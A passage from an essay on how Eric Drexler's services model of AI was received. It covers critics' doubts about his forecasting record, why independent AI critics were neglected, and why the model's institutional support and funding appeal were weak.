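Drexler's critics asked in 2019 whether customers would want agents, and customers have since bought them. It matters who owns the largest models because his plans assume that people can choose among independent systems. If three companies own all the best models, an organisation can't easily find ten AI critics that differ from one another.

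Other readers doubted that Drexler deserved this much attention. One pointed to a 1995 exercise in which seven futurists predicted the next thirty years or so, and an evaluation had ranked Drexler last. He had expected machines that build products atom by atom, the revival of people frozen after death, and copies of human minds running on computers. The admirer replied that Drexler could still be right if these things took twice as long. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would happen in the next thirty years.

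Another reader recalled that Drexler correctly predicted in 1986 that there would be a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and noted that he has almost stopped giving dates. A poor record on dates doesn't refute an argument about how AI systems could be organised. It is more relevant to his forecast that services would arrive well before general agents, which was about timing even though it gave no year.

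### Why only parts of the model caught on

The evidence explains much of what lasted and what was dropped. Language models contradicted two expectations, that general ability would come from joining narrow parts and that agents would add little value, and most people dropped both. Language models also made it easy to divide work into separate roles, and that idea spread.

But convenience and secrecy explain the neglect of independent critics better than evidence does. Nobody has shown that such critics are useless, and the finding that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes strengthens the case for finding critics that differ.

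Having a team mattered more to a line of work's survival than having the institute. The AI governance team left in 2021 and flourished outside, and Dalrymple found a much larger budget at ARIA than he could have expected from an Oxford faculty that had frozen hiring. The services model depended on Drexler alone, and he also worked on nanotechnology and, with Sandberg and Toby Ord, on why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on how rare intelligent life may be. The institute probably made this dependence worse by deliberately giving little weight to plans and structure.

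The report's length and loose terms also did some harm, and Drexler's later writing could be just as hard to follow. The enthusiast who surveyed related designs in 2023 had to guess what Drexler meant by "open" in "open agency". But Rohin Shah and Scott Alexander explained the services model clearly to large audiences within months of the report's release. Many of their readers understood it and still expected agents to outcompete services, so a shorter report would probably not have changed the outcome much.

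A more important weakness was that the model gave funders little to pay for. Drexler proposed research topics, including models of approval, structured systems, and the conditions under which a group of services starts to behave like an agent, but none came with a test of success. Dalrymple's design needed a world model, a specification and a verifier, and ARIA could assign these parts to different teams with deadlines. His plan was far more ambitious and relied on less proven technology, but it was easier to turn into a research programme. Companies continued to sell AI services without such a programme.

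The report also lost its audience when language models arrived. Within a few years, safety researchers could study powerful general systems directly, and Drexler's examples began to look dated, even those whose lessons still applied.

Drexler may have had more influence than is documented. The admirer who wrote the reading guide once hoped that others would translate the ideas for new audiences, but now thinks people should absorb and reinvent them, and he names essays of his own that came about this way. People who reinvent an idea often have no particular sentence to cite, so some of the resemblances in the table are probably due to Drexler's influence, though this doesn't show which ones.
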